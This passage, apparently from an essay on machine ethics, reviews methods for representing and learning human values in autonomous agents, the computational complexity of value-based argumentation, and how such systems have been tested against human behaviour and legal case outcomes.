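Explicit values are meant to preserve the reasons that a preference ordering leaves out, but a program that learns values from preferences may recover only what the preferences contained. *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents* raises a similar objection to learning ethics from examples of good behaviour, because the goal behind each example stays hidden, perhaps even from the designer. The paper recommends that people keep control of each value's meaning by turning the value into a permanent goal that an agent can satisfy to varying degrees.

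Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues have two answers. Their program learns from comparisons under each value as well as from overall choices, and it has to get the meanings right before it fits the weights. Ordinary reward learning has no such intermediate stage. They also accept that this costs accuracy, which they consider a fair price for being able to explain preferences in terms of values. Their experiments show how large the price is:

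| What the program had to do | Share of choices matched | Agreement with the given meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the meanings first, then fit one set of weights | 75.0% | 100% |
| Learn both together, with priority for the meanings | 80.7% | 100% |
| The same, with three groups | 84.5% | 100% |
| Learn both together, with little priority for the meanings | 89.5% | time 64%, cost 90%, comfort 95% |
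| Fit the choices without regard to values | 96.4% | about 50% or less |

The last program predicted the choices best, but its scores for "time", "cost" and "comfort" were unrelated to actual time, cost or comfort. The fourth program is easier to misread, because its weights look like an ordinary statement of priorities, but its "time" score disagrees with actual travel time in more than a third of comparisons. The paper reports no test on choices left out of training, so part of the more flexible programs' advantage may come from overfitting.

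The difference between the first two rows shows how overall choices can shape a meaning even when the program respects every comparison. Suppose a traveller prefers a fast train to a cheap one, and the cheap one to a compromise between them. The fast train scores 1 for time and 0 for money, and the cheap train scores 0 for time and 1 for money. If the compromise scores 0.3 for each, weights of 0.6 for time and 0.4 for money put the trains in the right order, with totals of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3. If the compromise instead scores 0.3 for time and 0.7 for money, no weights work, because ranking the fast train above the cheap one requires more weight on time than on money, and ranking the cheap train above the compromise requires the reverse. Both sets of scores rank the trains the same way on speed and on price, so the program uses the traveller's choices to decide between the two sets.

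Comfort gave the program even more freedom. In 28 per cent of the choices, one route had fewer changes and the other a shorter interval, so the program could define comfort in whatever way fitted the data. With a single group, it put 99 per cent of the weight on comfort, and Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suspect that this freedom was the reason. In a model with only a few values, the most loosely defined one can account for whatever the others don't explain, so a passenger who wanted a window seat or hated a particular station would also have been classed as someone who values comfort.

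The old problem is therefore only partly solved. Comparisons under each value add information that overall choices lack. If someone had also asked Ruth and Owen which method each found more private, their answers would have distinguished Ruth's concern for privacy from Owen's concern for company. But the weights still come from behaviour, and the method assumes that people choose according to their values, so a habit like Owen's would still produce the wrong weights. The meanings are also hard to inspect because they are inside neural networks, as Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge. Nobody can read a network the way a person can read Osman and d'Inverno's formula for fairness and notice that it is upside down.

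### Asking people what they meant

Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues (2023), in *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems*, argue that neither questionnaires nor behaviour is enough to identify people's values. People give incomplete answers to abstract questions about their values, and these answers often don't match what they do. Their behaviour is hard to interpret because they are seldom aware of the values behind it. Liscio and colleagues therefore want programs to consider the reasons people give for particular choices, and to help people reflect on those reasons and discuss them with others.

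They divide *value inference* into three tasks: identifying which values matter in a situation, estimating how each person ranks them, and combining the individual rankings into one for the group. In their example, citizens use an online platform to discuss rules for the COVID-19 pandemic. The system estimates that a participant called Amber has values quite unlike those of the group. Her software agent considers whether the list is missing a value she holds, whether the system misinterpreted her behaviour, or whether it combined everyone's values in a way that misrepresents how she compares with the group. The agent can ask her why she voted for a particular proposal and show her which values it found in her comments, so that she understands any difference from the group that remains.

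This is only a research proposal, but it addresses the weakness in the train study. If an agent had asked passengers why they chose a route, it could have found out whether "comfort" was the right word. Explicit values help here because they give the agent something specific to ask about.

Combining people's values itself requires an ethical choice. Suppose ten people rate the importance of privacy from 0 to 10. Nine answer 2 and one answers 10. A *utilitarian* method, which stays as close as possible to the majority, gives 2. An *egalitarian* method, which minimises the distance to the person furthest away, gives 6. The egalitarian method protects minorities, but Liscio and colleagues warn that it can be sensitive to a single false report. If the tenth person's honest answer were 6, answering 10 would move the egalitarian result from 4 to 6, while the utilitarian result would stay at 2.

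Osman and d'Inverno suggest that the choice of who defines the values depends on the setting. A company might define the values of the robot it sells, a board of staff might do so for a hospital, and the users of a help app could vote on them. At a Barcelona hospital, the doctors started from the four standard principles of medical ethics: beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice. Cost efficiency, pain control and quality of life came up during the discussions. Three doctors agreed that justice was the most important of the four and beneficence the least, though patients might well have ranked them differently.

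### When meanings differ or change

Both learning methods assume that everyone understands the values in roughly the same way. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues accept that this assumption may fail in multicultural societies, but it can also fail within a single town. Tzeng and Dignum describe a dispute about a factory that pollutes the surrounding countryside, in which both sides appeal to the same value, the good of the community. One person defends the factory because it brings jobs, while another opposes it because of the pollution.

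A program that defined the good of the community as clean air and water would wrongly conclude that the factory's defender cares little about the community. Giving each person a separate taxonomy would avoid this mistake. In Osman and d'Inverno's notation, an agent can have one taxonomy for its own values and another for the values it believes someone else holds. *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents* also allows each agent its own meaning for a value, and proposes that the agents negotiate shared norms. The two sides could then agree on an emissions limit without agreeing on what is good for the community.

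Values also change over time. Osman and d'Inverno list five kinds of change, taken from research on technology design. A new value can appear, a value can become relevant to a situation, its importance can rise or fall, people can come to understand it differently, and they can translate it into different practical requirements. Their taxonomy can represent all five, since a designer can add nodes, change numbers or attach new properties. But the taxonomy does not detect changes, and neither will a program trained on one fixed set of data.

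A program that keeps learning has to distinguish lasting changes from temporary compromises. Tzeng and Dignum give the example of an employee who values honesty but whose manager asks them to keep some information from a client during negotiations. A virtual assistant that learned from that week's emails might conclude that honesty no longer matters to the employee and start writing evasive messages to everyone. But if it ignored the emails because they conflicted with its earlier estimate, it might miss a real change of mind. Tzeng and Dignum conclude that machines should reason about values over long periods, but the assistant has to keep writing emails in the meantime. It could ask the employee whether withholding the information was an exception.

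## Can such reasoning be computed and tested?

A designer may want a machine to act only on arguments that everyone could accept, however they rank the values involved. There are k! ways to rank k values, which is 6 for three values, 120 for five and 3,628,800 for ten, the length of Schwartz's list. Kim, Ordyniak and Szeider (2011), in *Algorithms and Complexity Results for Persuasive Argumentation*, consider it impractical to check every ordering of ten values. That may be too pessimistic for small disputes, since a program that takes a millisecond per ordering would finish in about an hour. With fifteen values, however, it would take 41 years.

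### One audience or every audience

This problem does not arise for a single audience with a total ordering of values, because the ordering breaks the cycles of attacks and the program can then settle the arguments one by one. Bench-Capon and colleagues note that the number of steps grows only in proportion to the number of arguments and attacks.

Without values, deciding whether some preferred extension contains a given argument is *NP-complete*. A program can check a proposed solution quickly, but most computer scientists believe that no method of finding one stays fast on all large cases. Values make the calculation easier for an audience with a settled ranking of values.

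The problem becomes hard again when the audience is not fixed. Deciding whether an argument is accepted under at least one total ordering of the values is NP-complete. Deciding whether it is accepted under every ordering is co-NP-complete. One ordering under which the argument is not accepted quickly proves that the answer is no, but there is no known short proof that the answer is yes. The problem can also be hard when values are left unranked. If an audience ranks no values, every attack remains in place, so the problem is the same as in Dung's framework.

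Finding an audience is much easier when the program is given a complete position, meaning every argument that the audience accepts. Bench-Capon and colleagues give an algorithm that does this in time proportional to the square of the number of arguments. If the program is given only one of the accepted arguments, it must also search for the rest of the position.

Kim and colleagues illustrate that search with a dispute about a city development project. Arguments *a* and *b* concern sustainability, *c* and *d* economics, and *e* and *f* traffic. To find an audience that accepts *a*, we can work backwards:

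1. *b* attacks *a*, and both concern sustainability, so no ranking can stop this attack.
2. Only *d* attacks *b*. For that attack to succeed, economics must rank above sustainability.
3. *c* attacks *d*, and both concern economics, so *f* has to defeat *c*. For this, traffic must rank above economics.
4. Nothing attacks *f*, so the search can stop.

Therefore, *a* is accepted under only one of the six orderings, which ranks traffic first, then economics, then sustainability. The search was short because each step had only one possible reply. To prove that the problem is hard in general, Kim and colleagues construct disputes with repeated choices between three replies, some of which rule out others later. With 20 such choices, there are about 3.5 billion combinations.

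### Which disputes are easy?

Paul Dunne, who worked with Bench-Capon on the original complexity results, conjectured that both questions become easy if at most two arguments share a value, or if there are few attacks between arguments with the same value. Kim and colleagues disprove both conjectures and identify some classes of dispute that are easy:

| Restriction on the dispute | Does some audience, or every audience, accept the argument? |
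|---|---|
| Every argument has its own value | trivial |
| At most two arguments share a value | hard, even with only one attack between arguments of the same value |
| At most two arguments share a value, and the arguments form two camps with no attacks inside either | solvable in polynomial time |
| At most three arguments share a value, and the attacks form a tree | hard |
| The graph of attacks between values is bipartite (two groups, with links only across them) | hard |
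| The *extended graph* has bounded treewidth | solvable in linear time |
| The number of arguments per value is bounded, and so is the treewidth of the graph of attacks between values | solvable in linear time |

The extended graph links two arguments if one attacks the other or if they share a value. *Treewidth* measures how far a graph is from being a tree, which has a treewidth of 1. The extended graph of the city dispute has a treewidth of 2. "Bounded" means that the treewidth stays below a fixed limit however large the dispute becomes. Linear time may not be fast in practice, because Kim and colleagues rely on a general theorem and say that its algorithms leave much room for improvement.

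All arguments with the same value are linked to one another in the extended graph, so a large group of them raises the treewidth. A debate with 100 arguments and two values has a treewidth of at least 49, which is far from tree-like, but it has only two orderings, and a program can try both. The hard cases are disputes with many values, several arguments for each, and many attacks among them. Hal's case is not like this, but a national debate about health policy could be.

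### The cost of building arguments

These results assume that someone has already supplied the arguments. In ASPIC+ the program has to build them, and there can be far more arguments than rules. Suppose the case for night visits to Mrs Ellis has ten steps, with two alternative rules for each step. Those 20 rules produce 1,024 arguments for the visits, and 40 rules over 20 steps produce more than a million.

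The number of arguments can even be infinite. For example, one rule may infer from Mrs Ellis being anxious that she is awake, and another from her being awake that she is anxious. If she is anxious, a program can apply these rules in turn forever, producing longer and longer arguments. The original definition of ASPIC+ also allowed infinitely long arguments, which never reach a premise. Later definitions exclude these, according to *Expressivity Results for Structured Argumentation Frameworks with Uncertain Rules and Premises* (2025), but still allow infinitely many finite arguments.

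*Complexity in finitary argumentation (extended version)* (Andrews and San Mauro, 2025) shows that some problems about infinite frameworks become much easier if each argument has only finitely many attackers. The loop can violate this condition, because it can produce infinitely many arguments that Mrs Ellis is anxious, all attacking the same argument that she is not. A simpler remedy is to stop the program from deriving a conclusion that the argument already contains.

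Some of the arguments are redundant. *Two forms of minimality in ASPIC+* (2017) explains that many systems require an argument to use a minimal set of premises, while ASPIC+ only excludes premises and rules that play no part in the derivation. If one argument uses only the bruises to conclude that Mrs Ellis needs help, and another also uses the fact that she lives alone, ASPIC+ builds both. A designer can add the stricter requirement, but it might exclude the stronger argument, because under the last-link method the longer argument's last rule might have a higher priority.

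Transition systems grow similarly. With the five options in the van example, two drivers have 25 joint actions and ten have 9,765,625. If each person can be in six states, as Hal and Carla can, ten people have more than 60 million combined states.

In *Taking Account of the Actions of Others in Value-based Reasoning*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2017) describe an agent that can choose an action without predicting exactly what others will do. The agent groups together all the joint actions that include its own action, then calculates how likely the others must be to cooperate for that action to be the best choice. This removes much guesswork about other people's values, but the agent still needs a model of the possible outcomes.

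### Building only the relevant arguments

A defender of argumentation can reply that a program doesn't need to build every argument to decide about the night visits. It can start with the argument for them, look for its attackers, then look for the attackers of those, and so on, ignoring the rest of its knowledge. If it finds every attacker at each step, it reaches the same verdict as a program that builds everything, because an argument with no chain of attacks leading to the argument for the visits cannot affect the verdict. The fewer arguments are connected to the question, the more computation this saves.

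A language model could go further and propose only the arguments that seem important, including some that no designer wrote rules for. But the verdict would then hold only for the arguments on its list, and a longer list would not steadily bring the verdict closer to the right one. For example, an audience that ranks property above life would accept the argument that Hal may take the insulin to save his life if the model listed only that argument. The audience would reject it if the model added Carla's property rights, and accept it again if the model also added that Hal will pay compensation.

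An incomplete list can also make the accepted conclusions contradict each other. Suppose the carers can afford a camera or a visitor but not both, and a strict rule records this. The model generates one argument that there should be a camera because Mrs Ellis falls, and another that there should be a visitor because she is lonely. Neither argument uses the strict rule, so neither attacks the other, and the program accepts both. In full ASPIC+, the program would extend the argument for the camera with the strict rule, conclude that there should be no visitor, and find the conflict. Modgil and Prakken's consistency results assume that the program has built all these extensions.

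Part of the guarantee can be recovered. To confirm that a set of arguments is admissible, a program only needs to find the arguments that attack its members and check that the set answers each one. A language model could therefore propose a position, and a slower program could search the rules for attacks that the model missed. If the position answers every attack, it is defensible, although an opposing position might be defensible too. The search would not reveal objections based on facts absent from the rules, which the language model may be better at finding.

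### Values in economic games

Most proposals for reasoning with values come with one small example chosen by their designers, such as a sprinkler or a secret cigarette. This is so common that the form Morgan and Wyner used to record each of the 57 articles they reviewed had a question about example scenarios but none about test results. An example can show that a system can represent a case, but it is little evidence of how often the system would decide well in cases its designers had not seen.

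Some researchers have compared their models with human behaviour in economic games. Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Value-Based Arguments in the Dictator Game*, model a game in which one player divides a sum of money and the other has no say. They use preferences over values, without numerical weights, to explain why people give money away and why their choices depend on how experimenters present the game. *Modeling Human Decision Making with Defeasible Logic Programming* (2020) uses a different argumentation system to reproduce survey answers about the same game.

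Atkinson and Bench-Capon's 2017 article covers the *Ultimatum Game*, in which the second player can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. A purely selfish second player would accept any offer, so a purely selfish first player would offer as little as possible. Most people do neither. The model gives each society a profile of weights for values such as one's own money, the other player's money, generosity and good relations with the other player. It then derives the best offer, which may depend on how likely the other player is to accept. Atkinson and Bench-Capon compare the results with the most common offers in an earlier study of small societies:

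| Society | How the profile describes it | Offer in the model | Most common real offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamelara, Indonesia | cooperative | equal | 50% |
| Orma, Kenya | used to trading | equal | 50% |
| Machiguenga, Peru | solitary | low | under 25% |
| Ache, Paraguay | willing to share | equal | 50% |
| Hadza, Tanzania | reluctant to share | equal, or low if acceptance is likelier than 0.4 | 50% in a large camp, 20% in a small one |
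| Gnau and Au, Papua New Guinea | wary of gifts, which create obligations | fair, or low if acceptance is likelier than 0.4 | 40% (Gnau), 30% (Au) |

The Hadza result is the most interesting. One profile accounts for both kinds of behaviour because people in the large camp rejected 80 per cent of low offers and people in the small camp only 31 per cent. The model fits the last row less well. The Gnau rejected 40 per cent of offers and the Au 27 per cent. Both groups therefore accepted well over 40 per cent, so the model should predict low offers from both. It could still be right about the Gnau if they rejected low offers much more often than other offers.

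The comparison is weak evidence because Atkinson and Bench-Capon chose the profiles themselves, knowing what each society had offered. With six adjustable weights and only a few possible offers, some profile was very likely to fit. They acknowledge that the profiles reflect their own opinions, and they describe a better test. Researchers would first establish people's values, for example with a questionnaire, and then see whether those values predict how the same people play.

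### Comparing values with other explanations

Mercuur, Dignum and Jonker (2019), in *The Value of Values and Norms in Social Simulation*, compare rival models on the same human data. Their agents do not argue, but the design is useful. In one model, agents care only about money and learn from experience. In another, they weigh wealth against fairness. In a third, they follow what they take to be the norm, and a fourth model mixes value-driven and norm-following agents. The human data come from five earlier studies of the Ultimatum Game. The table shows how much of a sum of 1,000 the first player demanded in the first round, and how often the second player accepted:

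| | Average demand | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 562 | 81% |
| Self-interested agents | 551 | 60% |
| Agents with values | 561 | 82% |
| Agents with norms | 494 | 50% |

The mixed model also matched people's behaviour if it contained few norm-followers. Over ten rounds it did better than the others, although no mixture reproduced everything people did. Agents with fixed values could not imitate how people's behaviour changed between rounds because they do not learn.

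The value-based model matches the human data closely partly because researchers tuned it. Mercuur and colleagues tried about 80,000 combinations of its two settings and reported the one closest to the data, while the self-interested model had only one setting to adjust. The best-fitting combination implies that the average person cares more about fairness than wealth, which researchers could check by asking people. Even a perfect match would show only that the model behaves as people do, not that it behaves ethically.

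### Predicting trade-secret cases

The most substantial test of arguments about values comes from law. *Modeling Purposive Legal Argumentation and Case Outcome Prediction Using Argument Schemes* (Grabmair, 2016) presents VJAP, a program that predicts whether a company will win a claim that someone misused its trade secrets. Experts had recorded which of 26 typical facts each case contained, such as the defendant having signed a nondisclosure agreement. VJAP connects these facts to four values: the owner's property interest, the owner's interest in confidentiality, fair competition, and the public's freedom to use public information.

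The VJAP program works backwards from the claim and builds arguments for both sides, using earlier cases in which a court made the same trade-off between values, even if the facts differed. In a case called AM-Skier, it builds an argument for the defendant that the information was only about customers and suppliers. According to this argument, that weakens the owner's property interest and strengthens the public's freedom to use the information, which together outweigh the product's uniqueness. The argument relies on a precedent in which the court ruled against the owner of a unique product, but there because competitors could have worked out the information by taking the product apart. VJAP then generates the owner's reply that nobody could do this in AM-Skier.

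To turn the arguments into a prediction, VJAP learns from past cases a weight for each effect of a fact on a value. It then calculates a confidence in the owner's claim and predicts that the owner will win if the confidence is above 0.5.

Grabmair (2017), in *Predicting trade secret case outcomes using argument schemes*, tested the program on 121 cases, of which the owner had won 74 and the defendant 47. The original collection had 186, but Grabmair left out cases in which every fact favoured the same side, since these require no balancing. He describes the accuracy as "competitive with common machine learning models", which predict outcomes without producing legal arguments. This accuracy suggests that a program can give reasons based on values without predicting much worse.

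The sample is small, however, and Grabmair accepts that the comparison was not statistically rigorous. With 121 cases, a measured accuracy of 80 per cent has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, enough to hide a real difference between two methods. A program that always predicted a win for the owner would be right 61 per cent of the time. Seven of the cases had the same facts as another case, which makes them easier to predict.

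It is also unclear how much the values contributed. Since each effect of a fact on a value has its own weight, the program might predict the outcomes well even if the values were badly chosen. Researchers could test this by connecting the facts to the values at random, retraining the program and seeing whether its accuracy falls.

### What a fair test would measure

None of these experiments compares argumentation about explicit values with another method on the same ethical tasks. Grabmair's comes closest, but it measures success by agreement with judges' decisions, which can be wrong.

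A fair test would give several systems the same cases, the same facts and the same amount of expert help. One system would evaluate arguments using explicit values, and another would use the same arguments with only a ranking. The others could be a system that follows a set of norms, a language model with a written ethical code, and a language model that proposes arguments for a formal system to evaluate. People who had not built any of the systems would write the cases after the designers had finished.

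Since people disagree about ethical cases, each system should serve a particular person and be judged by that person's considered opinion. Ruth would first describe her values, then decide the test cases herself without seeing the system's answers. Agreement with Ruth is only one thing to measure, because the main claims for explicit values concern new situations, explanation and correction:

| Claim to test | Procedure | Result that would count against explicit values |
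|---|---|---|
| They handle new options better | Add an option, such as the mattress sensor, after the systems have learned Ruth's preferences | A bare ranking does as well after asking Ruth one question |
| They give the real reasons for a decision | Change the fact that the explanation relies on and run the system again | The decision often stays the same when the explanation implies that it should change |
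| They make mistakes easier to correct | Ask Ruth to correct a wrong decision, then count the new mistakes in other cases | Editing a sentence in a written code works as well |
| They bring out the relevant objections | Ask independent people to list objections, then count those the system missed | A language model on its own misses fewer |

The researchers should also record how many hours each system took to build and how long each decision took. Otherwise, a formal model could win merely because an expert had spent weeks on it. They should report hard choices separately, since a system that hands a choice between incommensurable options back to Ruth has not necessarily failed.

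Such a test would need far more cases than researchers in this field usually have. To reliably distinguish 80 per cent accuracy from 85 per cent, they would need about 900 cases per system if they tested each system on different cases, and probably fewer if they tested all the systems on the same ones.
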